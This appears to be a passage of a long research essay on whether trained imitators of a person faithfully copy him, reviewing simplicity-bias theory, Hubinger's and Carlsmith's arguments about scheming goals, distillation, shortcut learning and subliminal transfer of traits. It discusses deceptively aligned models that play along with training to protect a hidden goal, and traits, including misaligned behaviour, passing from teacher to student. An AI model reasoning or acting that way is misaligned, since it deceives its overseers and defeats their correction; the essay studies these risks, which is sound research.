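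In the proof, each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights. A program can describe a network with k non-zero weights by listing them, using about log2 k bits for the position of each and a few more for its value. The shortest program for f cannot be longer than this list, so the length of that program sets a minimum for k.

For the other half, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large matrix. Each non-zero entry can hold about log2 k bits because its position carries information. The rest of the network reads the program from the matrix and runs it.

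By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights. But the formula holds only in the limit of very long programs, and a million bits is far from that limit. The matrix in Musat's construction would use about 376,000 non-zero entries for a program of that length, and still about twice the formula's number for a program of a trillion bits. At a million bits, a 20-bit difference between a copy and a stand-in changes the formula's number by only about one weight. The theorem's errors are much larger than that, so it can't be used to predict which of the two a network would prefer.

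The result also applies only to the best possible network, and only if the strength of the weight decay suits the complexity of the task. Musat does not analyse how training finds such a network. Under the theorem, small weights are a reason to expect short programs, so the optimiser and the weight penalty have a role that guess-and-check leaves out.

Musat found no such link for networks with random weights. If all the weights are drawn independently from one distribution and the network grows without limit, the expected number of non-zero weights either becomes infinite or settles at a finite value. If it becomes infinite, almost no sampled network has a small norm. If it stays finite, the few non-zero weights almost never connect, so almost every sampled network produces no output.

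A probability that falls exponentially with the weight norm also fails, because the probabilities of all the functions add up to infinity. The norm grows more slowly than K, so the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of complex functions. For two functions of about a million bits that differ by 20 bits, a bias of 2^−norm, with the norm measured in units of δ^p, would favour the simpler one by only about 2 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 for a bias of 2^−K.

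### What a goal costs in parameters

Carlsmith's analysis concerns scheming in general, but much of it applies to an imitator. He distinguishes two ways to measure the simplicity of what a network does. Re-writing simplicity, the measure Hubinger uses, is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It depends on the choice of language, and it assumes that the network has a definite algorithm, which Belrose questions. Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

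Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because training has to economise on parameters. A model that encodes one ability in fewer parameters can use the rest to improve its score elsewhere. He finds this the most compelling reason to think that SGD selects for simplicity. He also mentions the Oxford group's evidence that random weights tend to produce simple functions, though he has not studied it in depth.

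If SGD does select for simplicity, schemers have the advantage that Hubinger described, since training can pick the simplest of many possible goals. Carlsmith estimates the size of this advantage in steps:

1. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average.
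2. If the simplest goal that leads to scheming took one parameter, leaving out the concept of honesty would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model's capacity.
3. A schemer needs the concept anyway, as Kirk also pointed out, so the saving shrinks to the extra cost of turning a known concept into a goal.
4. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could serve as goals. A string of 50 bits is enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model's capacity.

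The last step assumes that the honest goal is about as easy to point to as an average concept. The size of any gap between the honest goal and a schemer's goals depends on how the model stores concepts, and nobody knows how a large network does this. As a simplified example, Carlsmith imagines a numbered list in which the developers' goal is at position 12,634 and some goals suited to a schemer are among the first 100. Writing out the position takes 14 bits for the developers' goal and at most 7 for the others, which gives the schemer's goals an advantage of at least 7 bits. If every position instead takes 50 bits, the advantage disappears.

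Carlsmith thinks concepts that matter during training might be easier to turn into goals. He notes that this would favor honest goals at least as much as dishonest ones, since the specified goal and the reward are prominent throughout training. Training an imitator on Bob's answers would make Bob prominent in the same way.

He draws out another consequence of a strong preference for simple goals. If training always arrived at the simplest long-term goal, whatever route it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, although hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this would happen. He also sees a tension with the idea that a schemer protects its goal by playing along with training. If SGD keeps simplifying the goal anyway, the original goal won't survive, and the model may have no reason to play along.

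The usual reason to expect a preference for simplicity also applies poorly to goals. A preference for simple patterns helps a model predict the world because real patterns are often simple. But there is no true goal for a model to discover, so SGD's success at prediction is weaker evidence that it will prefer simple goals. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

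That conclusion depends on how a difference in length affects selection. Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a trillion, and freeing them would raise the score by a negligible amount. But if the chance of getting a model falls as 2^−K, an advantage of 50 bits makes the simpler model about 10^15 times as probable. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, while Hubinger's argument depends on something close to that assumption.

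### A gap of 20 bits

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a stand-in is 20 bits simpler than a faithful copy in whatever language the network's bias follows. Suppose also that a model's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−aK), where K is its complexity in bits and a measures how strongly the network favours simplicity. The prior odds for the stand-in are then 2^(20a) to 1, which is about a million to 1 if a = 1 and 32 to 1 if a = 0.25. The data must outweigh these odds before the faithful copy becomes more probable.

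Data can reverse the odds if the two models make different predictions. The evidence from one example, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the models gave to the answer that actually came. If the copy gave Bob's answer a probability of 71 per cent and the stand-in gave it 50 per cent, the example provides about 0.5 bits of evidence for the copy. Call an example distinguishing if it provides evidence of this size. After n such examples, the odds for the stand-in are

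2^(aΔ − 0.5n) to 1

where Δ is the stand-in's advantage in bits. They reach 1 to 1 when n = aΔ / 0.5. The table also includes an advantage of 50 bits, which is Carlsmith's upper estimate for a pointer to a goal.

| Advantage of the stand-in | Slope a | Prior odds for the stand-in | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 40 |
| 20 bits | 0.25 | 32 to 1 | 10 |
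| 50 bits | 1 | about 10^15 to 1 | 100 |
| 50 bits | 0.25 | about 5,800 to 1 | 25 |

These numbers are small for a training set of millions of answers, even where the prior odds look overwhelming. If one answer in a million is distinguishing, 40 million answers cancel a 20-bit advantage at full slope. Ruling out several stand-ins would take only slightly longer. A thousand equally simple ones together add about 10 bits to the prior odds, which 20 more distinguishing examples would cancel. If a stand-in assigns probability 1 to an answer and Bob gives a different one, that single example eliminates it.

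But if the stand-in gives exactly Bob's answers on every training example, n is zero, and the odds stay at their prior value however much data the developers collect. This applies to a deceptively aligned imitator, and also to a harmless stand-in that leaves out a habit Bob never showed in the data.

When no example distinguishes the models, the result depends only on the advantage and the slope, and nobody has measured either for a large language model. In the seven-input experiments, the strongly biased network was close to a = 1 and the chaotic one was well below it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly undoes the architecture's bias. If they are right, models trained with Adam would have a lower effective slope.

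### How the amount of data changes what networks learn

The same arithmetic appears in Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, who tested it on trained networks. They use the same two-part description as the argument for copies, which counts the model's length once and the cost of its errors for every example. The best model for N examples is then the one that minimises

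model cost + N × excess data cost

where the excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per example that the model needs compared with the true pattern. A complex model with better predictions takes over from a simple one once N exceeds the difference in model costs divided by the difference in data costs. For a gap of 20 bits and a difference of 0.5 bits per example, the switch comes at 40 examples, as in the table.

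In their experiments, networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below a threshold. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the answer and a small pattern at the edge, called a watermark, which could reveal the answer to a network that had memorised many such patterns. The colour was the easiest clue to learn, followed by the digit's shape and then the watermark. The researchers trained networks on different amounts of data. To find out which clue a network used, they scrambled one clue at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

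To measure a model's length in bits, researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one clue was informative, and added up how much worse the predictions were at each stage than those of the finished network. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

The measured complexity of the clues predicted how much data the networks would need before switching from one clue to another. With little data, networks relied on the colour, and with more data they switched to the digit. In the tests with watermarks, they relied on the digit until there was enough data to justify memorising the watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually because a real network can use several clues at once.

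This method avoids the arbitrary choice of programming language, because the network and its training algorithm serve as the language. Marty and colleagues state that the description length depends on the learner, whose built-in knowledge can shorten the descriptions of some rules. Pre-training would have the same effect, because a model that has learned from a lot of human text needs fewer additional bits to describe Bob. It could therefore copy Bob faithfully with less data.

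Musat describes a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to build this into the theory by measuring programs that have access to all existing information. Carlsmith's third step applies the same idea to goals by counting only what a goal adds to a model that already understands the world.

The watermark results matter for imitation because more data do not always move a network towards the rule its developers intended. A network with enough data will use any clue that improves prediction. For Bob, such clues could include signs of which project an answer came from and regular mistakes in the recording. The advantage of a model that used them would grow with the size of the training set.

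The researchers could measure the complexity of a colour or a digit because they built the images and could scramble everything else. It is hard to see how anyone could build a dataset that varies only an imitator's aims. If two models with different aims give the same answers throughout training, they need the same number of extra bits to encode the data, and no value of N makes the learner switch.

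### One pattern of behaviour, many motives

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't determine the person's aims, and a preference for simplicity doesn't help much. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for systems that infer what a person wants from what the person does. They represent the person's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They then try to split the policy into a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's mistakes and biases.

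Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner always connects the two. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest split. But the simplest splits include these absurd ones, applied here to Bob:

- Bob wants nothing, and his planner outputs his policy regardless of the reward.
- Bob gets a reward of 1 for whatever he happens to do and 0 for anything else, and his planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
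- Bob gets a reward of −1 for whatever he happens to do and 0 for anything else, and his planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof uses two small programs. One recovers Bob's policy from any correct split by running the planner on the reward function, and the other turns that policy into any of the three absurd splits. So none of the absurd splits can be much longer than the shortest correct split. The result assumes a "reasonable" language, in which these operations take few bits, since someone could always invent a language that describes the true split with a single symbol.

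Similarly, if Bob wants humanity to flourish and plans fairly well, an almost equally short split has him wanting the opposite, with a planner that reverses the sign of everything he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true split is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact size of every human bias. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as rational.

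All these splits produce the same actions in every situation, so the theorem does not imply that an imitator of Bob will behave badly. It shows that simplicity and behaviour together cannot establish whether the imitator shares Bob's aims. Hubinger's comparison of three kinds of model assumes that a network contains a goal separate from its planning, and that the goal's length could be measured. It might be possible to tell from the network's weights whether it contains a separate goal, but not from its answers.

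The difference between splits becomes dangerous when someone separates the goal from the planner. Suppose developers infer Bob's reward function from his behaviour and give it to a more capable system to maximise. If they have chosen a split in which Bob wants nothing, or the opposite of what he really wants, the new system will not do what Bob would have done. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that choosing the right split requires assumptions about what people want, or what counts as rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Anyone who wants to improve on Bob's actions needs these assumptions, though an imitator that only reproduces his actions does not.

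### What extra reasoning costs

If a measure of simplicity penalizes computation, a deceptive model scores as less simple because of the extra reasoning it does before each answer. How much less simple depends on the size of the penalty.

One standard measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. If a stand-in does 10 per cent more computation than the copy, that adds about 0.14 bits, and the stand-in would have to run about a million times as long as the copy to lose an advantage of 20 bits. Running time matters much more for the simulated universes in Christiano's argument. Running for 10^60 steps instead of 10^15 adds about 150 bits, which outweighs the 30-bit advantage in the example of the beings who supply Bob's answers.

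Measuring simplicity by circuit size penalizes extra computation more heavily. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops, so each step of the computation needs its own gates. The argument from minimal circuits considers the smallest circuit that gives the right answers in training. Such a circuit cannot contain a part that only works out whether to keep imitating, because the answers would be the same without it. Cohen and Hutter made the same point about a subagent that always approves the imitating part's answer.

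Like theirs, the argument assumes that the imitation would work just as well without the scheming part, so it doesn't apply if imitation and scheming use the same gates. It also covers only the smallest circuit, which training may not find.

Hubinger's comparison counts the time that extra reasoning takes, but Carlsmith points out that the reasoning may also need extra parameters. He estimates that a simple goal saves at most about 50 parameters. A single unit added to a layer with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 incoming weights, so the extra reasoning could easily need more parameters than the goal saves. However, a capable model already has general reasoning abilities, and scheming could reuse them just as a goal can reuse an existing concept. The number of extra parameters could then also be close to zero.

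The measure of simplicity that applies depends partly on the architecture. According to Musat, Jacot proved in 2025 that for a common type of network without loops, the smallest weight norm needed to approximate a function is related to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. For looped networks, Musat's theorem relates the norm to the length of a program, and the program can run for any length of time without increasing the norm. Penalising weights therefore discourages extra computation in a network without loops but not in a looped one.

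Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering resemble looped networks in this respect, since they reuse the same weights for every word. Musat cites proofs that such models can in principle carry out any computation. The distillation step in iterated amplification trains a model to answer directly, in one pass, which is closer to a circuit. Letting an imitator reason at length before each answer removes much of this penalty, unless developers also penalise long reasoning.

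## What experiments show about how closely imitators copy

Nobody can look inside Bob or run him again on a different question, so experimenters mostly study imitators of easier targets, such as another neural network, a small machine with known rules, or a recorded driver. With these targets they can check whether an imitator gives the same outputs, computes them in the same way, and picks up the target's preferences.

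### Students that disagree with their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat and a 25 per cent chance of showing a dog, those probabilities contain more information about the teacher than the label "cat" does.

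In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student and teacher give the same top answer on new images. In many of their tests, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

Copying worked in an easy case. A small teacher trained on only 200 handwritten digits got about 15 per cent of new digits wrong. With enough images labelled by the teacher, up to about 750,000, the student agreed with it on more than 99 per cent of new digits, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

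Distillation worked much less well for a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of new photographs, even after the researchers doubled the distillation data by adding 50,000 artificial images. When the distillation set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been copying the teacher exactly.

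Agreement can also exaggerate how much a student has copied, because two accurate networks agree wherever both are right. Stanton and his co-authors therefore trained other students on an independent teacher. In tests where the teacher combined several networks, these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

The students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation, so the mismatch probably isn't explained entirely by many different functions fitting the data, as in the seven-input tables. Agreement on the distillation data was 95 per cent with the 50,000 artificial images added, and 60 per cent with heavily altered images. For a smaller, 20-layer network, agreement was 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000. Giving the student more capacity had very little effect on agreement.

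The researchers then started the 20-layer student at points on the straight line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way to the teacher or less settled on a poor solution. One that started 37.5 per cent of the way reached nearly 100 per cent agreement with the teacher. Stanton and his co-authors conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning that matching weights exist but training does not find them.

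This limits what simplicity bias can explain here. The posterior over functions includes only functions that fit the data, and these students did not fully fit the data. They lost detail, and their differences from the teacher need not come from a preference for shorter computations. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the students had aims.

The kind of training target also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only part of the teacher's training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students trained on the correct labels got 35 per cent of new photographs right, and those trained on the teacher's probabilities got 61 per cent. Softening the correct labels by spreading a little probability evenly over the other classes added only about half a point, so the benefit came from the teacher's particular probabilities. Students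 trained on those probabilities also had internal representations closer to the teacher's than students trained on labels did, especially when data were scarce.

Developers can record what Bob answered, but not how likely he was to give each of the other answers. An imitator of Bob therefore learns less about its target from each example than a student trained on a network's probabilities does.

### Networks that use only the simplest cue

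Disagreement with a teacher does not show what the student has left out. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew every cue and how simple it was. They counted a cue as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to make full use of it. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers that belonged to one of two classes, and any one of the numbers was enough to separate the classes perfectly. The first number needed only one cut, while each of the other 49 needed four because the classes alternated in five bands.

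To see which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one group of cues at a time, as Marty and colleagues later did. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex cues did not affect its performance, and the distribution of its raw scores stayed essentially the same. When the researchers removed the simple cue, networks learned the complex ones perfectly. In another test, networks still relied on a single simple cue instead of 249 complex ones.

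An experiment with images gave the same result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

Choosing the simple cue could be harmless when the cues are equally good, so the researchers also made it worse than the others. For a tenth of the examples it carried no information, which limits any network that relies on it alone to 95 per cent accuracy. The complex cues, now with seven bands, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. Searching over four settings of SGD did not help. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately misleading inputs removed the problem on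 Shah and colleagues' datasets.

The result also complicates the theory that gradient descent tends to find boundaries with large margins. A boundary that used all 50 numbers would have been much farther from the examples, but training did not find it. For a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer, Shah and his colleagues prove that gradient descent relies on the simple cue even if its margin is much smaller.

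Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for simplicity bias comes from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. They give a general definition of the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks moved on to a more complex cue when they had more data, so the extreme form of the bias may not hold in every setting.

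An imitator can go wrong when different cues agree throughout its training data. Suppose Bob approves a request only after checking who sent it and what it asks for, and that trusted senders in the training data never ask for anything unreasonable. An imitator could learn to check only the sender. It would match Bob on every request in the data, but it would also approve harmful requests from trusted senders. The imitator would have missed part of Bob's judgement, with serious consequences, but it would have no aim that Bob lacks.

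### Clones that repeat the last action

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict an expert's action from what the expert could observe at the time. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving the model more information can make it perform worse. The model learns which observations correlate with the expert's actions, but training gives it no information about which ones cause them. They found the problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

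*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines a common version of the problem, which it calls the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. Suppose a recorded driver switches between braking and accelerating every five seconds on average, and the recording has ten frames a second. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is right on 49 frames out of 50. But when the model itself drives, the previous action is its own, so once it stops at a junction, it stays there.

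A model could avoid this by using only the current frame, but a single image does not show how fast other cars are moving. Yet *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports that models given the history sometimes perform worse than models given only the latest observation.

De Haan and his co-authors identify the real causes by letting the model act in its environment or by asking the expert. Asking the expert is similar to what Cohen and colleagues' imitator does when its models disagree. The method in the 2020 copycat paper needs only recordings because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue.

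A copycat imitates a driver with a different and far shorter rule. The rule doesn't capture when to change actions, which is the most important part of the driver's computation. The copycat therefore makes large errors despite scoring well on the recordings, and these errors can be explained without assuming it has a goal.

### Shortcuts through a step-by-step procedure

Researchers can compare an imitator's procedure with its target's when the target is a machine with known rules. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, used 19 machines that each have a fixed set of states and a rule for moving to the next state after each input symbol. The simplest computes parity by switching between two states whenever the input is a one.

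Imitating such a machine one symbol at a time takes 100 steps for 100 symbols. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 1 and 16 layers, which is too few to carry out 100 steps one after another in a single pass. Yet for every machine, the best of 20 training runs predicted the states with more than 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences. The networks had not memorised the answers, because they had seen at most a million of the roughly 10^30 possible sequences of 100 zeros and ones.

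The paper proves that shortcuts exist for all such machines. Each symbol defines a map from old states to new ones. A layer can combine the maps of neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next layer can combine the pairs, and after seven layers the result covers up to 128 symbols. A single layer is enough for parity. Its attention step adds up all the ones at once, and its remaining units then look up whether the total is odd.

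Both shortcuts are exact if the network learns them completely, like the rule in the shuffling task that skips whole cycles. But the second step for parity is a table of totals that the network has to learn from examples. All but a few in 100,000 random sequences of 100 symbols contain between 30 and 70 ones, so training on such sequences rarely shows the network the other totals. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of ones in the test sequences moved away from the proportion used in training. It also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

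A transformer could also learn the step-by-step method when the researchers had it write out each intermediate state and made it attend mainly to recent ones. It then kept perfect accuracy on the unfamiliar proportions and longer sequences.

This is the clearest case of an imitator that matches its target's outputs by a different computation. The limited number of layers explains the difference better than program length does, because the step-by-step rule for parity is about as short as a rule can be. The result also suggests that developers can influence the computation by choosing what to record. An imitator trained only on Bob's final answers can learn a shortcut, whereas training on his intermediate steps pushes it towards his method, though the written steps might not be the ones Bob actually used.

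In one task, tracking an agent that moves along a line, Liu, Ash and their co-authors found attention patterns that agreed with their proof. They do not claim that the trained networks contain exactly the shortcuts from their proofs.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict a process very accurately without learning the quantities that govern it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

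They then retrained the model on a small amount of data to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need little data for this, because force depends only on the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. Next, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's force predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, none of them Newton's. In one formula, the force depended only on the mass of one body, through a cosine of a cosine. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law for every sample.

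Experiments with the board game Othello show more exactly what such models leave out. Vafa and colleagues trained models on millions of games, written as lists of moves, and about 90 per cent of the next moves the models rated most likely were legal. The researchers then retrained a model to reconstruct the board. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong, yet their legal moves often matched those of the true board. The models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same moves, keeping as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

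An imitator trained only to predict Bob's next words could likewise fail to distinguish two states of Bob's mind that usually lead to the same words. It would make mistakes when used for a purpose where the difference matters. Such an imitator would have lost detail about Bob's mind, and it might also compute his words differently than he does. However, the test measures how a model learns a new task, and doesn't directly show how the model calculated the orbits.

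The failure also depends on how the researchers set up the model. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own random starting code, so before training the codes for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the trained model's codes gave only a rough map of space.

The researchers' own transformers used continuous coordinates and trained on slightly noisy histories, so small errors did not build up. On simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, these models fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited the model to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's theory.

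For a single planet, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law predict the same orbit. Which of the two the network learned to compute depended on how far back it could look. This suggests that architecture can determine how an imitator works as well as what it outputs. Someone training a model to imitate a person would not know which architectural restriction matches the way that person thinks.

### Comparing circuits

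Comparing a teacher network with its student is easier than comparing a network with a person, because researchers can look inside both networks. They search for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares the circuits of teachers and their distilled students, and notes that students often develop alternative strategies to approximate the teacher with fewer weights.

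A smaller student cannot copy its teacher's internal structure exactly. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studies DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model distilled from the twelve-layer GPT-2. The components in the teacher's upper layers have no direct counterpart in the student. To do the same task, the student must perform those components' functions elsewhere or in another way.

Ordinary distillation rewards a student model only for matching its teacher's outputs, so any similarity between their circuits is a by-product. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) also trains chosen components of a student with about a billion weights to behave like corresponding components of a teacher with about eight billion. The paper presents itself as the first known attempt to treat distillation as the transfer of a particular mechanism. This additional training needs a target whose components researchers can measure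 and match, so it cannot be used to imitate a person.

Similar internal signals also do not guarantee similar answers. In another test, Stanton and colleagues gave students the same initial random weights as the teacher. The students' internal signals became slightly more like the teacher's, but the students agreed with it on 77.1 per cent of new images, against 77.2 per cent for students with different initial weights.

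### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the students have had less in common with their teachers than the training was meant to give them. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, they have more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and to let this affect its answers.
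2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask the second copy about its favourite animal.

When two copies of a model serve as teacher and student, the student often names the teacher's favourite animal, even though it was trained only on numbers the teacher generated. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect between models that started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs pulls a student towards the teacher if both start from the same weights.

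*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version of the reasoning. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ. Here Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher moved along it when it acquired its trait. If training changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ

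The product δ·Δ is positive when the student's step points partly in the teacher's direction, and a small enough step then brings the student closer to the teacher. For example, if ε = 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees to Δ, the product is 0.05 and the squared distance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91.

A simplified case shows why the product should be positive. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the number lists changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on the lists differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its change is δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, and therefore

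δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if, to this level of approximation, the teacher's trait has no effect on the lists. The student moves towards the teacher's weights, and so towards its trait, even though the lists never mention an animal. For a student that starts from different weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait, and the argument gives no reason to expect the student to pick up the trait.

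### What a shared starting point implies

A student whose starting weights are close to those of a teacher with a preference for owls tends to end up with that preference too. If simplicity alone determined what the student learned, its starting weights would not matter, because the architecture and the data determine which functions fit and which of these is simplest. A model that continues the lists well and has a preference for owls is also not obviously simpler than one that continues them equally well without that preference.

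Measuring simplicity from the starting point can repair the account. The simplest solution is then the one whose changes take the shortest description. A slight shift towards owls may be a compact way to adjust the probabilities of many numbers at once. Some evidence from Nief and colleagues fits this reading. They trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix of limited rank. When the rank was below 64, a single direction in this matrix reproduced most of the effect. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Nobody has measured how long a description each change needs, so this reading remains a guess.

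The student also has to start close to the trained teacher, since Stanton and colleagues' students gained nothing from starting at the teacher's initial random weights. Those teachers' weights had changed a lot during training, while the derivation assumes only a small change. In subliminal learning, teacher and student both start from the same fully trained language model, and the teacher differs from it only by an instruction or a short period of further training.

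Tang and colleagues separated these conditions using families of small language models that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or the data themselves. They compared each student with control students that had learned from number lists without the trait. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and the median gain in that probability among those students.

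| Model family | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Order of data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training data only | 48% | 3.4 |
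| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, including between models of different sizes and architectures, so the models do not need to start from the same weights. It was much stronger between copies of the same trained model. Sharing only the initial random weights clearly increased transfer in Pythia, but in OLMo sharing the training data increased it more. In Pythia, transfer between different models was often strongest after the student had trained long enough to become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

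Part of the explanation is that the lists themselves carry information about the preference. Tang and her co-authors built artificial lists by drawing each number at random, according to how often it came first in the teacher's lists. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A filter that removes every mention of an animal does not remove these frequencies.

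In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Copies of the same model then had no consistent advantage in transfer, which occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities included those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced transfer.

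Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained under one standard opening instruction named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, against 9 per cent before training. The figure was only 13 per cent when the test had no opening instruction. They regard the effect as fragile and attribute it to LoRA and the wording around the questions. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA and with plain SGD, but in a much smaller model.

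A student may pick up part of the mechanism behind a teacher's trait along with the trait itself. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers gave the teacher a bias by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal signals at chosen layers. After training, part of the same pattern appeared in the student's signals at those layers. In the strictest sense of copying, this is a closer copy than any of the image classifiers achieved, although it concerns one simple preference.

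The same paper cites two studies in which students acquired misaligned behaviour from a teacher in this way. This would be a danger for iterated amplification, where the new model might start from the weights of the model whose copies helped write its training answers. A fault in the old model could then pass to the new one through answers that look harmless. No experiment described here has tested this, and the argument does not apply to Bob's own traits, because Bob has no weights for the imitator to start near.

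### Abilities that a teacher keeps hidden

A teacher may also have abilities that its answers do not reveal. Developers sometimes train a model to stop using an ability, but a little retraining may bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed an ability in each teacher by one of three methods, then distilled the teacher into a student with random starting weights. One set of experiments used Korean and English text, and another used arithmetic and English text. The researchers compared how readily the teacher and the student relearned the ability, using a model trained without the relevant material as a reference. The paper concludes that distillation makes the removal of an ability more robust.

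A student with random starting weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs, so it learns little about an ability that no longer affects them. It still imitates the teacher's behaviour with that ability suppressed, but it copies the teacher's internals less completely. This is useful to developers who want to remove the ability.

The unlearning experiments do not show whether distillation also removes hidden aims. A suppressed ability contributes nothing to the answers, but a deceptive model gives the right answers because of its aim. A student could learn to give those answers without the aim, as Cohen and Hutter would expect, or it could reproduce the planning behind them.

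### No imitator acquired aims because they were simpler

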